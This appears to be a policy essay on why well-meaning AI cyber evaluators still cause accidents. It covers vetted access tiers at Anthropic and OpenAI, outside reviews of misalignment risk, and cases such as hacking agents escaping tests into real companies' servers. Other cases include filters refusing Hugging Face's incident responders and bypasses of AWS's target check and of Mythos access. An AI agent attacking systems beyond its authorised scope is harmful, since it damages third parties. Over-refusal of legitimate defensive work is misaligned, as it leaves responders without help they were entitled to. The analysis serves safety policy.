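High-reliability theorists do not think good motives are enough. They also expect leaders to put safety ahead of output and to pay for training and spare capacity. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested their theory and Charles Perrow's normal accident theory on the US nuclear arsenal. Everyone involved wanted to prevent an accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found a long series of near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook what was probably a bear for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin,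 faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors to their planes, but an officer stopped them before they took off. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

### Evidence from laboratories and aviation

US laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins must report any theft, loss or release, so a single system covers both accidents and theft. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) reviewed 727 reports from 2004 to 2010, of which 639 concerned possible releases and 88 possible losses. They found no thefts, but they found that eleven laboratory workers had caught infections, none of them fatal.

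Accidents were therefore far more common than detected theft among people with approved access. Deliberate misuse killed more people, however. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The figures don't include hours worked, so they can't show whether well-meaning scientists have a low accident rate, but they do show that a steady number of accidents still happens despite training, vetting and good motives.

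Deadlines can affect laboratories too. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978, after the disease had disappeared in nature. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus and was due to close at the end of the year. Its head had increased the pace of work to finish in time. Official investigators criticised the laboratory's safety practices, although how the virus reached Parker remains in dispute.

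Aviation offers better evidence that good intentions can prevent accidents by making people willing to report mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake while approaching the same airport. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

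The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. The regulator generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Intent matters here because pilots who fear punishment for an honest mistake will keep quiet about it, and other pilots will repeat it.

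Evaluators have begun to do something similar without such a system. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed an accident, and said it followed a "blameless postmortem culture" by approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But Irregular waited to publish its account until all its affected customers had commented. With a confidential system, it could have warned other testing firms as soon as it understood the problem.

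It is hard to measure how much blame-free reporting has contributed to aviation safety, because flying has become safer for many other reasons. After the TWA crash, for example, the regulator also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA itself cautions against calculating accident rates from voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. Rates calculated from evaluators' disclosures would be unreliable for the same reason.

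### Work that cancels the gain

Even careful evaluators can be more likely than careless users to cause an accident, because they instruct capable models to attack, repeat each test many times and switch off the misuse classifiers. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three incidents from its July report.

The expected number of accidents is

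runs × chance per run without precautions × share of accidents that precautions miss

Suppose an evaluator carries out 20,000 hacking runs, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident, and its precautions prevent 90 per cent of accidents. It should expect one accident. A careless company that uses a filtered agent for 2,000 office tasks, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident, and takes no further precautions should expect 0.1. The evaluator is much more careful but should still expect ten times as many accidents. It would have to prevent 99 per cent of accidents, rather than 90 per cent, to match the company.

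Good intentions are also part of the reason evaluators do such dangerous work. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry. He argues that such a company has far more influence if its models are among the most advanced. A company that accepts this reasoning will build and test more dangerous models because it wants to prevent harm. The tests may well be worth the danger if they prevent enough misuse, but that wouldn't make accidents during them less likely.

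Some of the danger was avoidable, though. Anthropic ran most of its cyber evaluations offline, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. An evaluator that limits access in these ways keeps more of the benefit of its precautions. The claim that nothing about the work cancels this benefit was weakest for tests with the classifiers off and the internet open, and is more plausible for tests in a closed sandbox.

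### The unilateralist's curse

Several careful organisations can be more dangerous together than any one of them alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes this problem. It arises when each member of a group can independently take an action that affects everyone, and does so if it thinks the action would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain errors, so the most optimistic member determines whether anyone acts.

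Suppose five well-meaning institutes are each deciding whether to run an unfiltered hacking agent with open internet access, and the test would do more harm than good. Each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and going ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one runs the test is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten institutes, the chance rises to about 65 per cent.

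Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position consider the others' views, for example by sharing their reasons or voting. If the test went ahead only when at least three of the five institutes approved, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But giving every institute a veto would create the opposite problem. If a test were worth running and each institute had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 per cent.

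Evaluators' errors are probably correlated. AISI wrote that open internet access and disabled classifiers had been common practice in the field, and institutes that follow the same practice will tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all five institutes misjudge the danger or none does. The chance of any bad test then falls to 10 per cent, but a misjudgement leads to five bad tests, so the expected number of bad tests is still 0.5, the same as with independent errors. A vote would not help in this case because the majority would share the mistake.

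### Outside reviewers

An outsider may notice a mistake that everyone inside an organisation shares. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. Three of the four companies later disclosed accidents in hacking tests, and Anthropic's January incident had already happened, unnoticed, by the time of the assessment. An outside review can be useful and still miss a danger outside its subject.

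In May, METR (2026) found that a February report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk from misalignment is low, whereas the company had previously rated it "very low". The argument relies on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

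Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had left out of the public version.

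If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, that is poor evidence that precautions keep it low, and those limits will not last as models improve. The review concerned catastrophes, however, so it provides little evidence about the chance that a test reaches a small company's server. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but readers cannot know whether it would have done so if the review had been less favourable.

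Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

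Giving outside reviewers access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A bank cannot choose its examiner or decide what the examiner must leave out, which weakens Anthropic's comparison of the embedded staff to bank examiners.

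Cotra thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Accidents during testing are easier for outsiders to examine. An examiner doesn't need to know the model's goals to check whether a sandbox has an internet connection, whether the task has a solution, and who has the authority to stop a run.

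### The missing comparison

Comparing the accident rates of well-meaning and malicious actors would help show whether good intentions make accidents less likely, but malicious actors publish no such rates. They certainly have accidents. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and reportedly reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, far more than any known testing accident has cost. But an accident rate can't be calculated from this one case, because nobody knows how many similar operations hit only their intended targets.

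Developers could make a partial comparison, since they hold records from both evaluators and the malicious users they ban. For each group, they could count how often per thousand runs the same model attacked a system the user had not chosen. However, the count would be misleadingly low for criminals who don't care whom they harm. An evaluator's agent has an accident whenever it breaks into a real company, but if a criminal tells an agent to rob any company with weak security, breaking into any such company is what the criminal asked for.

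A comparison among evaluators would be fairer and easier. Several could run the same test with the same model in a sealed copy of the internet, varying one precaution at a time, such as the wording of the scope or the use of a live monitor. If they also recorded which precautions each organisation used before the experiment, they could learn whether the people who cared most had chosen effective precautions.

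## Rules that grant access according to intent

Developers have no accident rates showing which users are safest, but they still have to decide who may use a powerful model without its usual filters. Anthropic and OpenAI base the decision mainly on who the applicants are and what they plan to do. This makes it harder for thieves to get the models, but it does much less to prevent accidents when an honest tester leaves a sandbox open.

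### Anthropic's two versions and three tiers

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model and cost the same. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gaps between their test scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

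Anthropic originally chose who could use Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 more. In October it opened applications for three tiers of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

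Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, each with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 who test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

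An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and both describe their security work. Anthropic also considers whether someone might later divert the capability or compel access to it, a risk it listed in an October version of the programme's page. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

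After approval, Anthropic normally keeps users' data to check for misuse, and people review what its automated monitors flag. The standard retention period for Mythos is 30 days, but some customers with an existing exemption can avoid it. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent", although few criminals will disclose their intent.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

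OpenAI began with a pilot that its *Trusted Access for Cyber* calls an "identity and trust-based framework". In August 2026 it expanded its Daybreak programme with two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the expansion came days after OpenAI delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

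Blue originally gave approved users general-purpose models without the system-level filters, and Red gave them models that OpenAI had trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of advanced hacking requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, with its filters on and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent under Red. Blue made little difference because Sol's own training still led it to refuse these requests.

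OpenAI has since tightened access to its strongest models. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but OpenAI now accepts only organisations for Red. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, asks about their intended use and monitors accounts. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and reduced refusals are off by default. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

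### Checks on competence and containment

The table shows what each company's published requirements include beyond identity and purpose.

| Tier | Evidence of skill | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | None listed | None listed |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Certificates, past work or professional standing | Applicant attests to outbound network controls |
| Anthropic, Specialized | No specific proof listed, but an in-depth review | Applicant attests to outbound network controls |
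| OpenAI, Blue | OpenAI may ask about security capabilities | Recommended practices |
| OpenAI, Red | OpenAI may ask about security capabilities | Recommended practices |

Anthropic checks for some competence, but mostly not the kind that prevents accidents. An established testing firm can support its Red Team application with a single item, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly recorded flaw. The credit shows that the firm can find weaknesses, but not that it can build a sandbox that will contain an AI agent. In-house teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. That rule reduces the risk of deliberate trespass, but an agent can still move from an approved system to one owned by a third party.

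Outbound network controls, which limit what an organisation's machines can reach, are the closest thing to a containment requirement. Applicants only have to attest to them, and Anthropic's published rules don't mention a test of whether they work. Anthropic believed that its own tests at Irregular had no internet access, so if it had attested to this, the attestation would have been false even though it was made in good faith.

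OpenAI advises Daybreak users to keep security work away from the open internet, test the boundaries of their sandboxes regularly and specify which systems are in scope. This is good advice, but OpenAI presents it as best practice rather than a condition of access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI does verify an organisation's security set-up, including a list of approved internet addresses from which the organisation can send requests to the model. The list helps stop someone using a stolen key, but it does not restrict what the organisation's agent can connect to.

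Anthropic could ask Red Team users who run agents on their own to confirm before each test that the sandbox is closed, as it already asks of its contracted evaluators.

### How vetting affects each risk

In an invented example, 2,000 organisations apply for an unfiltered hacking agent, and 20 of them are fronts for criminals. The developer vets the applicants and rejects 18 of the fronts and, by mistake, 99 of the 1,980 honest organisations. Each year, an honest organisation has a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident with the unfiltered agent and a 1 in 5,000 chance with a filtered one.

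| Policy | Criminal fronts with the unfiltered agent | Expected accidents a year among honest organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered agent for everyone | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unfiltered agent for approved applicants | 2 | 3.8 |
| Unfiltered agent for everyone | 20 | 4.0 |

Vetting excludes 90 per cent of the criminals but prevents only about 5 per cent of the accidents that would occur if everyone had the unfiltered agent, because nearly all the honest organisations are approved. Accidents are almost ten times as common as they would be if everyone had the filtered agent. If the developer also checked applicants' sandboxes and this prevented 80 per cent of accidents among approved users, the expected number of accidents would fall to about 0.8.

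The increase depends on how many accidents the filters would stop. Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped all three incidents Anthropic reported in July, so the effect can be large. But many approved users only analyse malware or review code, and an agent that doesn't attack systems has fewer ways to harm third parties.

Some conditions of access reduce the risk of both misuse and accidents. Background checks and hardware security keys make it harder for a thief to get in, and outbound network controls, if they work, could also contain a stray agent. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak users to turn on a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions in advance, which could stop an honest user's agent from deleting something important.

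Monitoring for misuse is less likely to catch accidents. If an approved tester's agent attacks the wrong furniture maker, its commands may look just like the work the developer approved. To notice the mistake, the developer would need a list of the systems in scope and a way to check the agent's targets against it.

### Hugging Face's blocked responders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

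Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which kept the attack data, and the credentials it contained, inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

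OpenAI had removed the filters from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack, filters blocked them from using the models they wanted. Neither group meant any harm, but OpenAI controlled the safeguards on its own models, while Hugging Face depended on how another company judged requests that looked suspicious.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes that offered legitimate responders a verified way around the filters. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes one for Opus and Sonnet, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the attack. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports the view of Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, that no leading provider offered such access, but her view overlooks these programmes.

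Kelley's complaint is still fair for a company that has not applied in advance. Forlini dates the attack to 9–13 July, so even a two-day wait, Anthropic's current target for Defense Access, would last about half as long as a similar attack. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an incident, but also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

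### The AWS testing agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells an AI tool, AWS Security Agent, that attacks customers' websites to find flaws the customers can repair. AWS asks the customer to prove control of the target's web domain, for example by adding a code to the domain's public records, rather than trying to judge the customer's motives for each test.

Security researcher Richard Fan showed that a user could bypass this check and point the agent at a site they did not own. A criminal could have used such a gap to attack a stranger's site with AWS's tool while appearing to AWS to be an ordinary customer with permission.

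Checking the target is still worthwhile because it can reduce both misuse and accidents. If the check works, neither a thief nor an honest employee who types the wrong address can send the agent to somebody else's shop. However, a check that catches typing errors may fail against someone trying to get around it, just as a checksum catches random transmission errors but not deliberate tampering. The check also has to apply throughout the test, because an agent that starts at an approved address may later use a link or a stolen password to reach an unapproved system.

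### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that a small group of people had been using Mythos Preview without approval. They had reportedly gained access through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic said it was investigating. Members of the group told Bloomberg that they wanted to try new models, not to cause trouble.

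If that is true, the group might have qualified for access under a rule based on intent. But Anthropic had not checked who they were or how they would control the model, and people with worse intentions could have used the same route. The vetting of approved partners did not help because these users never applied.

Every new approved organisation also adds employees, suppliers and passwords that could let an outsider in. Roughly 200 organisations were taking part in Project Glasswing after Anthropic expanded it. If each had, say, an independent 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider reach the model in a given year, the chance of this happening at least once that year would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

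Anthropic's current rules address some of this risk. Approved organisations must either replace long-lived access keys often or stop using them, and Red Team users must work on devices their organisation controls. These measures protect against outsiders better than closer scrutiny of the applicant's motives would.

### Legal protection for good-faith research

Intent can also determine who is prosecuted. In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

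The policy therefore considers how carefully researchers act as well as their purpose. A researcher who tests a furniture maker's website for a flaw, stops at the first customer record and reports the problem has a good chance of protection. One who downloads every record to prove the same flaw exists has a much weaker claim, even with the same motive.

The policy is less useful for the testing accidents of 2026. An agent that enters a real shop's server to find a flag is not trying to make that shop safer, so the evaluator's good purpose applies to the test rather than the break-in. The evaluator's better defence is usually that it did not intend to access the shop's systems. The policy also only guides federal prosecutors. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop the shop from suing, and the Justice Department can change it without a vote in Congress.

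Researchers who look for faults in AI models can also lose their accounts for breaking a developer's terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure and protecting users. A technical safe harbour would protect such researchers from losing their accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies.

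These proposals have mostly led to voluntary measures. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because many of the obstacles to this research came from companies' terms rather than the ban. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a safe harbour that companies can choose to adopt for AI research. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general safe harbour for AI research.

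A safe harbour for testing a model also does not give researchers permission to test other people's systems with it. OpenAI could promise not to ban a researcher who gets its agent to misbehave, but it cannot waive another company's right to sue if the agent damages that company's server. A useful safe harbour would therefore require researchers to contain the agent and stop testing if it reaches someone else's system.

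### Wider or tighter access

Supporters of wider access argue that filters hurt defenders more than attackers, because attackers can download an unfiltered model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is built on open models, says that "defenders need the same capabilities" in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble.

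The Hugging Face case supports part of this argument. The company's staff needed a model to read attack commands, and refusing that help protected nobody. But they did not need an agent that could carry out a new attack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, which also draws on the case, still accepts that models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts. Developers can help many more defenders with analysis without helping all of them develop exploits.

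The argument for tighter access is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic started Project Glasswing because it expected other actors to soon have abilities similar to those of its Mythos Preview model, and it wanted defenders to repair important software first. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A head start of a few months is less valuable if defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them.

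Tighter access can also exclude the people it is supposed to help. In June 2026, the US government received reports that someone had bypassed Fable 5's cyber filters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that a 12 June White House directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, frustrating cybersecurity customers. The government later lifted the restrictions.

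Nationality is easier to check than motive, but it is a very rough guide to the risk of either misuse or accidents. If Anthropic had been able to apply the directive to each user separately, it would have had to bar a careful French defender but could have let in an American thief.

The arguments on both sides are mostly about misuse and don't settle how to prevent accidents. A hospital that uses a model to read its own logs poses little danger to third parties, so a developer can reasonably approve it quickly based on its identity and purpose. A firm that runs an unfiltered agent that can reach the internet poses much more danger, even if its motives are just as good. The developer could require that firm to have a recent test of the sandbox, a list of approved targets that the software enforces, and a person who can stop the run. These checks would slow down some honest testers, but they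 would reduce the chance that an honest tester's agent attacks a third party, which examining the tester's motives more closely would not do.
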